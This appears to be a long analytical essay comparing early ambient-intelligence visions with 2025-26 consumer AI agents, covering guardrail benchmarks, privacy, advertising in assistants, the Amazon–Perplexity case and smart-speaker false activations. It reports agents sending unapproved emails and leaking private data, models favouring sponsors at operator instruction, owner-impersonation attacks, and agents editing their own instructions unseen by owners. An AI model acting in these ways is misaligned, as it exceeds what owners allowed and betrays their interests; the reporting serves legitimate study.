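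*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test, which measures both whether agents finish errands and whether they stay within their owners' wishes. The test takes place in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with working websites, inboxes and telephone lines. Some tasks contained a trap. For example, the owner might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the owner had not yet approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. Each trap had a matching control in which acting was right, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They compared Fo with OpenClaw and with three language models that had the same tools as Fo but only basic instructions.

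| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

A company testing its own product has an incentive to choose tasks that suit it, and Olieslagers and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw had fewer tools. The comparison between Fo with and without guardrails is more trustworthy, because the rest of the system stayed the same. With the guardrails on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, but a separate check held them back and the assistant asked the owner. The safer behaviour came partly from the system around the model, so an owner who judges an agent by its model alone will miss it.

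Eden's "not even close" referred to the agent that bargains for Maria. He wrote of the D-Me that "we are nowhere close" to a physically embedded system that learns from people and can be trusted to respond. The embedding has not happened, but it matters little when the agent can run in the cloud and reach its owner through a phone. His doubt about learning was already out of date in February, since OpenClaw kept a lasting memory of its owner and could act on it. His doubt about trust has held up better. The best result in the table still has a violation in about one trap run in seventeen, although the company's staff read the flagged cases and judged none of them a clear harm. Dots run on a later model than the GPT-5.6 Sol in this test and may do better, but few people would yet let one deal with their family unsupervised.

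### Whose voice is it?

The script doesn't mention whether the D-Me tells callers they are talking to a machine. The careful copy of Dimitrios's accent suggests that it doesn't. Duplex raised the same question in 2018, when the receptionists in Google's recordings seemed unaware they were talking to software. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and some laws now require disclosure in certain settings.

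The argument against disclosing the software is that a call goes more smoothly if nobody has to think about it. That is fair for a translated call, where a person chose the words and the software only translates them. When the D-Me stalls Dimitrios's wife, the software chooses the words, and he doesn't know what it has committed him to, though she might plan her evening around it. The familiar voice makes this worse than a call from Duplex, because a restaurant mainly needs to know that the booking is genuine, whereas she believes she is talking to her husband. Disclosure therefore seems most important when software composes the message and imitates someone the listener knows.

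An agent doesn't need to copy its owner's accent in writing, so email it sends from the owner's account looks like the owner's own. Shapira and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents separate names and addresses, and OpenAI avoided it for text messages by limiting a dot's conversations to its owner. Both arrangements are sensible, but they give up much of what made the D-Me attractive.

Copied voices also weaken the D-Me's own way of identifying people. It puts the wife's call through partly because it recognises her voice, which a fraudster could now copy. Text-based agents have a similar weakness. In *Agents of Chaos*, one of the successful attacks was to impersonate an agent's owner. Shapira and colleagues point out that a displayed name does not prove authority.

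There is much less evidence about the people who reach an agent instead of its owner. Ma and colleagues studied owners, and most experiments ask owners how they feel about an agent that speaks for them. The wife complained that she wanted to talk to her husband, so an agent that told her it was an agent would still not satisfy her.

### Does an old profile still speak for its owner?

A feature like Dimitrios's unused settings later appeared in OpenClaw. The first time the agent runs, it holds one introductory conversation in which the owner names it, gives it a personality and supplies some basic facts. OpenClaw saves the answers in files and feeds them to the language model on every turn, so the agent may still act on the owner's job, partner or dislike of telephone calls months after the owner mentioned it.

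OpenClaw can correct itself, which the experts only hinted at. The agent writes daily logs and a longer-term memory, and it can edit all of its files, including the profile and its own operating instructions. This reduces the risk that the profile will become outdated, but it also means the agent's description of its owner can change without the owner's approval. The phrase "as designed by him" becomes less accurate each month, even if each edit is reasonable. An owner can read the files, but Dimitrios probably wouldn't, because he feels confident in his D-Me.

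Noticing change is one of the things agents do worst. *ClawMark* (2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks in which the agent works as a colleague over several simulated days while information changes. The models failed 31.6% of more than 10,000 checks overall, and 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed an unannounced change. These changes were in the agents' working environment. A change in an owner's character would presumably be harder to detect, because there may be no record of it.

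A rich memory can make an agent less careful about looking things up. Olieslagers and colleagues found that when a request depended on the owner's contacts, a model with only basic instructions searched the address book first. Fo often checked its memory of the owner instead, found nothing, and then either asked the owner or wrote without the missing information.

Lost data creates a different problem from old data, since Dimitrios can't tell what his provider's crash removed. His D-Me keeps answering calls using the data that remains. OpenClaw added full backups in October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026). A backup like this would have helped him recover the missing data, although it would also have restored anything that was out of date when he made it.

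### What may one agent tell another?

The exchange about the medicine is the most original part of the script and the hardest to judge. Dimitrios's D-Me keeps his name private but uses his medical history to help a stranger. If the old man's device can trace the reply, it may be able to infer that someone nearby has a heart complaint. Neither man sees the full exchange. Eden asks why the old man's device doesn't look the information up online. For pharmacies and alternative drugs, that is surely the better design, because it needs no data from Dimitrios and a pharmacist is a safer guide to substitutes than another patient's device.

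Some exchanges do need personal data, and for those, three privacy levels are too crude. Olieslagers and colleagues follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that whether a fact may be shared depends on both the fact and the setting it is shared in. A home address belongs on a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. Whichever of the three levels Dimitrios gave his address, it would be wrong in one of those cases. The old man in the metro station is a stranger, so he presumably belongs to none of the three groups.

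Current agents handle such cases unevenly. In the traps where private information could leak into a shared email thread, the three models with basic instructions avoided a violation in 62%, 74% and 82% of runs, and Fo did so in 91%. Fo's software still put a relative's diagnosis or the owner's telephone number into messages, but the guardrail usually removed it before delivery. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents also passed unsafe practices on to other agents, a danger the experts did not foresee when they imagined D-Mes sharing information.

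One remedy is to interrupt the owner, as the D-Me does when the wife's call becomes pressing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested when an agent should do this. Their 450 American participants supplied real personal information and marked what they did not want others to know. Each participant then watched or supervised an agent that took part in a group chat for them, either with two simulated colleagues about work or with two simulated relatives about a family trip.

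In the experiment, the agent could use all of the person's information, only what the person had not marked as sensitive, or none. It could send every message freely, ask for approval each time, or ask only when a second language model detected something sensitive. Each of the nine combinations had about 50 people.

People whose agents had full access worried most about privacy and trusted the agent least. Blocking only the sensitive items restored almost as much trust as blocking everything, which supports the basic idea behind Dimitrios's privacy levels. However, Zhang and colleagues call this a best case, since the settings were fresh and the software enforced them perfectly. They add that privacy preferences depend on the situation, change over time and are hard to determine reliably.

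More surprisingly, people felt more in control when the agent asked them to approve only risky messages than when it asked them to approve every message, although approving every message gave them more actual power. Selective asking also reduced the extra worry that came with full access. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them.

People who dealt with the selective agent also noticed leaks somewhat more often, with 68% correctly identifying whether private information had got out, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. With at most 150 people in each group, a gap of six points could easily be chance. The more secure finding is that many people missed leaks of information they had marked as private minutes earlier, even with the message in front of them. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini,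 a small model from 2024, so its leaks are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the finding about people is less likely to be out of date.

The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 disclosures, and people who experienced a missed warning tended to trust the agent less. Fo's guardrail, by contrast, removed too much. In most of the messages it changed, it cut something the owner had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property's address, and the recipient sometimes lacked information it needed. A D-Me with the same fault might have deleted the names of the drugs to protect Dimitrios, leaving the old man in the metro station without his medicine.

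## Carmen's shopping and machines that buy

Carmen, the main character in the third ISTAG scenario, has guests coming to dinner and wants to bake a cake. At breakfast, her refrigerator displays the recipe and highlights the ingredients she lacks, milk and eggs. She finishes her shopping list on its screen and asks for delivery to the nearest collection point. Radio tags on the goods let her follow the order during the day, and she can approve what the system finds or ask for alternatives.

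As Carmen walks from the metro to work, a device she wears alerts her that a Chardonnay she once marked as a favourite is on promotion, and she adds it to the order. The corner shop where she collects her order has closed by the time she gets there, but her goods are waiting in a "smart delivery box". When she takes them out, the system registers the payment and clears her list, so the refrigerator's screen will be blank when she gets home.

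Ducatel and colleagues thought this kind of commerce could revive local shops by giving them a role in distribution. Lockers and parcel counters in corner shops are now common, although online shoppers usually pay when they order, not when they open the box.

Carmen decides on every purchase herself. The wine alert is harder to classify because it both reminds her of something she likes and advertises a promotion. It is unclear from the script who paid for the alert, but a seller may well have, since the ISTAG experts expected advertising to fund some services.

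### Silent commerce

The consultancy Accenture went further with "silent commerce", which took the buying decision away from the shopper (Bohn, Coroama and colleagues, 2004, *Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing*). Its "autonomous purchasing objects" included a photocopier that ordered its own paper and a Barbie doll that bought its own clothes. The doll would detect what it was wearing, compare that with its existing wardrobe and wirelessly order more from the manufacturer, using the child's pocket money. It could shop constantly, "even though the owner might not know it". Mattel, which makes Barbie, apparently had its lawyers intervene, and Accenture's website then mentioned only "a doll".

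Anyone can check whether a photocopier has run out of paper, but somebody has to decide how many tennis outfits are enough for a doll. In Accenture's example, the company that makes the doll also sells the clothes, so it benefits when the doll buys more.

Bohn and colleagues imagined a refrigerator with a similar conflict. It would recommend recipes based on its contents and the local supermarket's discounts, and it would collect reward points whenever its owner stocked a promoted brand. They also thought detailed profiles would let sellers charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Amazon had already tried individual prices for DVDs but dropped them almost immediately because customers were furious. Smart goods could also help buyers. A used car that kept a reliable record of its own repairs, for example, would leave its buyer less dependent on the seller's honesty.

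### The mirror that sells a holiday

Brey used such examples to argue about whose interests a smart object serves. He accepted that designers could make one that served only its owner's needs, but thought this unlikely because companies were developing ambient intelligence partly to learn about customers and sell to them. A seller could influence the object during its design or later through the network.

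Brey then argues that an object that infers its owner's needs has to choose which ones to mention. If sellers can influence that choice, the object will emphasise needs that a product could satisfy, play down the rest, and present the seller's interests as the owner's needs. Finally, Brey argues that people who trust a device may accept its suggestions as advice, whereas an advertiser has to persuade people who know it wants their money. Businesses could then rely on the device's authority as well as their own arguments.

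His example is a bathroom mirror about ten years in the future, or around 2016. It tells a man called George that he and his wife look tired and that he has been working too hard. It has checked with his employer's AI that the company can spare him, and it has found an eight-day trip to Hawaii for $900. The price holds if he presses "yes" within ten minutes.

The example is a good one because everything the mirror tells George could be true. He may really need a rest, but the mirror doesn't suggest that he leave work earlier, which would cost him nothing and earn the travel company nothing. Brey had no data on how such devices behaved, since hardly any existed, so he based his forecast on commercial incentives.

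### Buttons, speakers and refrigerators

Companies tried silent commerce first on household supplies. In 2015 Amazon introduced Dash buttons, each of which ordered one product, such as a detergent, and invited manufacturers to build automatic reordering into printers and washing machines. A Munich court ruled in January 2019 that the buttons broke German consumer law, partly because customers did not see the price when they pressed them. Amazon stopped selling them within weeks, saying that customers had moved to other ways of reordering. Printers that order their own ink have done better. They closely resemble Accenture's photocopier, and their owners can easily check whether the ink has run out.

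Smart speakers led to unintended purchases. In early 2017 news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had asked Amazon's Alexa for a dollhouse, and that one had arrived with four pounds of biscuits. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the request on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Most people never made a habit of buying by voice. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had used them to buy anything that year, a figure Amazon disputed.

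In March 2017 some owners of Google's speaker asked for their morning summary and heard, after the weather and the traffic, that Disney's new *Beauty and the Beast* was opening that day. Google denied that this was an advertisement and removed it after complaints. The announcement resembled Brey's mirror in its timing and tone, but it was not based on an inference about what the listener needed.

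Carmen's refrigerator screen is blank, but in late 2025 Samsung began showing advertisements on the screens of some refrigerators in American homes. Owners can turn the ads off.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising reached AI assistants at about the same time. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to the AI summaries above its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT pilot was reportedly generating revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

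So far, companies mostly keep advertisements separate from advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the companies' official documents and found that they were cautious and clearly labelled sponsored units. ChatGPT's advertisements may appear below its answers for some people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Google's can appear above or below a summary and, in some countries, inside it. Meta has a shopping mode in its assistant and personalises advertising across its apps. The paper found no official description of paid advertising inside several other assistants, including Google's Gemini app and xAI's Grok.

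OpenAI promised at the start of its pilot that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. Outsiders can't easily check these companies' descriptions of their own products.

Commercial interests can also affect results without an advertisement. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some merchants inside ChatGPT, and charged those merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said it did not favour their products in its results. But when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. This is a mild case, since buyers may benefit from a faster purchase, and OpenAI disclosed it. It is still the kind of influence at the design stage Brey had in mind.

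### Can sellers steer an agent?

*Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment on whether models will favour a sponsor when the operating company's instructions nudge them to. Researchers gave 23 leading models such instructions, then had them help a customer choose a flight. Most recommended the sponsored flight, although it cost about twice as much.

The follow-up study repeated the test on twelve models, ten open-source and two from OpenAI, and added four kinds of request that customers could use to protect themselves. The most effective reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models. A customer can get this protection by asking for a table, which takes about thirty tokens, or about twenty words.

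These results support the middle of Brey's argument, with one large reservation. They show that many models will put a sponsor ahead of a customer if their operator instructs them to, but not that any company has given such an instruction to a product people use. The defence also works better for flights than it would for George. A table clearly shows that one flight costs twice as much as another, but a table of holidays would still leave out the option of staying at home.

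Sellers can also influence an agent without help from the company that made it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this with ACES, a mock online shop where researchers can change one feature of a listing at a time and measure how an agent's choices change. A product's position on the page had a large effect, which differed between models. Small edits to a product's title could also substantially change its share of purchases.

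Millions of people may use the same model to shop, so its mistakes can affect far more households than one person's bad shopping does. In the ACES tests, updating a model could move demand from one seller to another even though nothing in the shop had changed. Bohn and colleagues had worried about automated decisions on this scale, citing the stock market crash of 1987, which happened partly because many traders used the same software and all received its signal to sell.

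Some advertising is now aimed at agents rather than their owners. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured servers that deliver advertisements through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Brey expected objects to persuade customers "after themselves having been 'convinced' by a business", an idea that sounded fanciful in 2006 but describes fairly literally what these advertisers want.

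### Agents that pay

Agents also needed a way to pay that banks and shops would accept. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that give an agent its own payment credentials, with limits that the cardholder sets. That September Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopper signs a digital "mandate". A shopper who will be absent can use it to specify what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. In November 2025 Amazon introduced a simpler feature, which Carmen could have used for her Chardonnay. It let customers tell Amazon's shopping assistant to buy an item once the price fell to a level they chose.

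A mandate makes it much harder for Accenture's doll to make hidden purchases, because a seller can ask for proof that the owner agreed. It does little to address the problem with George's mirror, because it could prove that he authorised a $900 trip but not that the trip was a good idea or that the mirror had looked for a better one.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The largest legal dispute about shopping agents is over whether a shop has to let them in. In 2025, Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that such products could not enter its store, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services,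 LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2026). Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned the order on 4 August.

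The decision depended on the meaning of "access" in the American law against computer hacking. The Ninth Circuit held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user enters Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's machine and do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. They stressed that they were not making a general law of AI agents, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

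Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, telling customers that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they agreed to. What a shop's terms can forbid is still an open question, which may matter more to shoppers than the ruling on hacking.

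Amazon and Perplexity each accuse the other of not serving the customer. Amazon told the court that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". It complained about Muse that agents bypass the personalisation in Amazon's pages and show people products chosen without regard to their history. According to The Decoder, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep control of shopping results driven by advertising.

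Both accusations are plausible. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers paying for better placement in its search results, and an agent that ignored those placements would cost it money. On the other hand, the ACES experiment gives some reason to doubt that agents choose well. The judges thought Amazon had weak evidence that the Assistant would harm its reputation, and neither side seems to have published a proper comparison of what shoppers pay with and without an agent.

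Amazon's demand for openness is more convincing than its claim about bad choices. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which in her view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to exclude, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to promote. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer to shoppers if shops also had to give a good reason for blocking an agent.

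The ruling calls the Assistant the user's tool, although Perplexity's servers send it instructions at every step. The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but not whose interests those instructions serve. Brey had warned about this kind of connection, because a company that can direct an agent over a network can also direct it towards a seller. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Perplexity has done so.

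### How much of Brey's argument has come true

Brey was right that sellers would pay for a place in trusted assistants and that the companies behind assistants would have reasons to accept the money, although some have refused it so far. In the most troubling part of his argument, the device hides the seller's interest inside its account of what the owner needs. The flight experiment shows that models could do this, but there is no good public evidence that a major assistant does it in ordinary use. That is only mildly reassuring, since each person gets a different answer and outsiders can't read the operator's instructions.

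Researchers are already working out how such a system might operate. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) models a food court whose restaurants pay to influence an assistant's recommendations. The assistant could be a kiosk or a personal agent in a pair of glasses, and a customer might tell it, "I want something spicy". The model also contains the best argument against Brey, which is that a sensible platform will limit advertisers' influence because pushy answers annoy customers. This argument is persuasive only for influence that customers notice, and they may not notice it when the assistant is as polite as George's mirror.

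People may not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that talk back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that, for some of them, included personalised product advertisements in its answers. Participants struggled to detect the advertising and even tended to prefer the answers that concealed it. This supports Brey's claim about trust, though the study measured what people thought of the answers, not what they went on to buy. American regulators already consider this kind of concealment deceptive. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 Federal Trade Commission policy against advertising that misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial.

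A label helps a person who reads the answer, but public testing would be more useful when an agent reads the page and completes the purchase alone. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes dashboards that show how each model responds to a product's position, price and endorsements, so that people could compare agents before trusting one with a credit card. These tests would have to cover the finished agent, including its operator's instructions, because testing the model alone would miss a nudge like the one in the flight experiment.

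Some proposals would push agents in the other direction. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) addresses the advertising income that websites lose when an agent reads their pages and its owner never sees the advertisements. Owners would probably prefer agents that omit the advertisements, and the companies that run agents gain nothing by passing them on. The paper suggests that publishers could share the revenue with those companies, or that a law could require agents to show a publisher's advertisements in return for access to its pages, much as some countries require cable companies to carry certain television channels. Publishers do need an income, but such a law would require the divided loyalty that Brey feared.

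## The home that listens

Brey's bathroom mirror had to observe George before it could tell him that he looked tired. Five years before Brey's article, Langheinrich (2001) had given four reasons in *Privacy by Design* why people who build ubiquitous computers should worry about privacy more than other computer scientists do. Such computers would be everywhere, so their design would affect every part of life, from crossing a street to sitting in the living room. They would also be invisible, so people would struggle to know when one was recording them. Sensors were improving fast, and Langheinrich expected microphones and cameras smaller than buttons, and clothes that could detect stress or fear. Finally, cheap storage and speech processing would let somebody record everything that happened and search it years later.

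Langheinrich wanted to prevent accidental eavesdropping and did not hope to stop professional spies. In his example, a woman has a coffee cup that records conversations to help her remember them. She leaves it in a colleague's office by mistake and discovers that evening that he spent most of the day gossiping about her. A court would probably reject the recording as evidence, but it would already have harmed both colleagues.

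European law already required explicit consent for most collection of personal data, but Langheinrich doubted that consent would work with hidden computers. Nobody walking down a busy street would press "OK" for each of several hundred devices. He also argued that people need a real alternative, because without one, "getting consent comes dangerously close to blackmailing". A visitor who has to enter a public building, for example, has no practical way to refuse unreasonable recording there. He thought the visitor should be able to refuse one function, such as location tracking, and still use the rest of the building.

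He also proposed simpler protections. Rooms and devices could broadcast a standard notice of what they record. A device could switch off its sensors when its owner was away, which would have solved the problem with the cup. Information could also stay in the building where it was collected, so that anyone who wanted it would have to go there.

### Borders inside a family

To examine surveillance in the home, Bohn and colleagues at ETH Zurich borrowed an idea from the sociologist Gary Marx. He argued that people feel surveillance as a violation when it crosses a personal border, and he described four kinds of border.

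- **Natural borders** are physical limits on observation, such as walls, clothing, darkness and sealed letters.
- **Social borders** are expectations that certain people, such as doctors or relatives, will keep things confidential.
- **Spatial and temporal borders** separate parts of a life, so that a wild adolescence doesn't follow someone into parenthood.
- **Ephemeral borders** protect moments that people expect everyone to forget, such as a careless remark.

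Bohn and colleagues thought privacy was a greater concern within families, even though family members already know so much about one another, because household systems handle more intimate information. An electronic message board might let a mother read a note her daughter meant for a sister. A household activity log might show that someone had a friend to stay on a weekend when they had told their grandmother they would be alone.

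Smart speakers later produced the same problem, because the account owner can usually look up what everyone else in the house has asked, even if the company keeps its promises. These speakers changed the ephemeral border most, since a remark in a kitchen used to leave no trace.

### How a smart speaker works

Amazon introduced its Echo speaker in 2014, and by 2019 it had sold more than 100 million devices with the Alexa assistant. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) gives the best public description of what happens inside an Echo. The researchers gained full control of a first-generation model and decrypted its communication with Amazon.

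The microphones are always on. A small program on the speaker searches the sound for the wake word, usually "Alexa", and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. The program is under two megabytes and can recognise only a few words. On the Echo that researchers examined, a score above 0.57 counted as the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 was a near miss, and the speaker uploaded nothing. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then.

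When a sound passes the threshold, the speaker turns on a light and starts sending audio to Amazon. The audio it sends starts about half a second before the wake word, because the speaker always keeps the last few moments of sound in a buffer. A more powerful program in Amazon's data centre then checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, it stops the upload, and the light and upload will have lasted only a second or two. Otherwise, Amazon's software transcribes the request, works out a reply and sends it back as a sound file.

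A voice recording can remain stored long after the device replies. In 2020 Amazon and Google let customers choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. Apple kept recordings for up to two years under a random identifier. Companies also had employees and contractors transcribe some recordings to help engineers improve the software.

A low threshold for detecting the wake word causes more false activations, in which the assistant starts recording although nobody said it, while a high one makes people repeat themselves. The second check is more accurate, but by the time it rejects a sound, at least a second or two of speech has left the house. If that recording is stored, it remains after the mistake is over, and a stranger may hear it during human review.

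The light was a fairly reliable sign of when a speaker was sending audio. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that the Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on, and network traffic patterns suggested the same for almost every other speaker they tested. The exception was a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It appeared to upload near misses with the light off, so that Xiaomi's servers could override the speaker's own detection result.

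Schönherr and colleagues also found that Amazon stored short audio "fingerprints" of its own television commercials on each Echo, so that the commercials would not set off millions of speakers. The speaker periodically reported to Amazon which fingerprints it had matched. The researchers warned that Amazon could use these reports to work out what a household watches, though they had no evidence that it did.

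### Counting false activations

Schönherr and colleagues counted false activations by putting eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and attaching a light sensor to each. They played 13 English samples twice each. The samples were about 24 hours long and came from television series, news broadcasts and collections of recorded speech. They then replayed every possible false activation ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or something closely related to it.

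| Wake word | Assistant | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | Microsoft | 197 |
| Alexa | Amazon | 99 |
| Computer | Amazon | 77 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 57 |
| Echo | Amazon | 43 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | Google | 16 |
| Hey Siri | Apple | 8 |

Most of the causes were phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also set off Alexa. The second check in the data centre accepted about half of the false activations, depending on the wake word, which could easily lead to recordings of ten seconds or more. Microsoft's check accepted only 8 of 197, so its speaker, which had by far the most false activations, uploaded fewer long recordings than its place in the table suggests.

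*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment from about the same time. A team in Boston and London played 134 hours of Netflix series, about a million words, to speakers in the US and UK. They filmed the speakers' lights, measured network traffic, and compared the results with the recordings that Amazon and Google listed in their customers' accounts. They found up to 0.95 false activations an hour. Most were short, but on some speakers a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a sensitive part of a conversation.

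The two teams got different results for Apple's speaker. It did best in the table above, but in the American half of the second experiment it misfired at 51 different points in the 134 hours, close to the worst result. The methods explain at least part of this difference. Schönherr and colleagues kept only false activations they could reproduce, whereas most of those Dubois and colleagues saw recurred in less than a quarter of their runs. Dubois and colleagues also counted it as a false activation if an actor said "Siri" without "hey". Any single figure for how often speakers misfire is therefore somewhat doubtful.

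The claim that smart speakers could activate by mistake up to 19 times a day became famous, appearing in reports such as TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*. The figure came from preliminary findings, which Dubois and colleagues replaced in July 2020 after improving their analysis. A rate per hour of dialogue is also more useful than a rate per day, since few households have television dialogue playing around the clock.

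Microsoft has since withdrawn Cortana from speakers, and the other companies have changed their hardware and software several times, but the problem remains. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), written by researchers at Samsung's American research laboratory, still calls false activations "a persistent challenge". They tested a remedy on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human reviewers had labelled as unintentional. The researchers assembled this set for testing, so it does not mean that a third of all activations are mistakes.

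Their system uses a language model to judge, after transcription, whether a person was addressing the assistant. If the person then says "stop" or ignores the answer, the system stores a description of the conditions and is more likely to treat speech as a false activation when they recur. With a strict confidence threshold, this memory raised the share of false activations caught from 25% to 41%. It also reduced the share of genuine requests wrongly blocked in difficult conditions, such as background noise, from about 11% to 6.5%. The system had learned from some of the test cases, so it may perform worse on new ones.

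Even with this help, the system missed most false activations. It can stop an assistant from ordering something because of a line in a film, but it acts only after the assistant has recorded and transcribed the speech, so it can't fully protect the privacy of conversations such as family arguments.

### From recordings to court cases

The best-known accident happened in Portland, Oregon, in 2018. An Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, who called to warn them. Amazon explained that the speaker had misheard a word as "Alexa", then misheard later parts of the conversation as a request to send a message, a contact's name and a confirmation. The accident closely resembled Langheinrich's coffee cup example, although nobody had moved the Echo.

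Most people learned in 2019 that humans reviewed voice assistant recordings. In April, Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon workers were listening to Alexa recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand recordings from Google's assistant and judged that 153 of them came from false activations. Later that month, *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Many companies paused their review programmes after the uproar. Apple apologised and made review optional.

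The fullest official account concerns children. In May 2023 the American government accused Amazon of breaking a law that protects the data of children under 13. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023), until September 2019 Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigated the case, said Amazon failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases even when parents asked it to delete them. The recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults.

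According to the FTC, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and for at least a year 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' recordings, though many had no business need for it. Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023) places this access between August 2018 and September 2019. Nobody has published how many of these employees played a recording.

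Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order also requires Amazon to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent objects, and to honour requests to delete recordings. It bars Amazon from improving its products with data that someone has asked it to delete. These terms probably matter more than the money, since Amazon made $25 million in sales roughly every 25 minutes that year.

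Customers sued Apple and Google over false activations. Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Both denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported that a judge gave Google's settlement preliminary approval in March and scheduled the final hearing for 1 October. Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* describes a class of about 30 million people. Divided equally, Google's payment would come to a little over two dollars each before legal fees.

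Settlements are weak evidence of what happened, because they end a case before a court has decided the facts. It's safe to conclude from them that false activations, which the companies' software was already designed to correct, recorded people. They don't establish what the companies did with the recordings.

### The option that Amazon withdrew

Some Echo owners once had something close to Langheinrich's idea of keeping information in the building. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the speaker process speech itself and send Amazon a transcript of the request instead of the audio. Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. According to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, the company told customers that new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its data centres, and that it had "decided to no longer support this feature".

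Amazon switched the affected customers to a setting that deletes each recording after processing the request (The Washington Times, 2025). This protects against long storage and human review. But before the change, these customers only had to trust that the speaker wasn't sending the audio. Now they have to trust Amazon to delete it, which is harder after the children's case. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they also lost Alexa's ability to recognise who is speaking.

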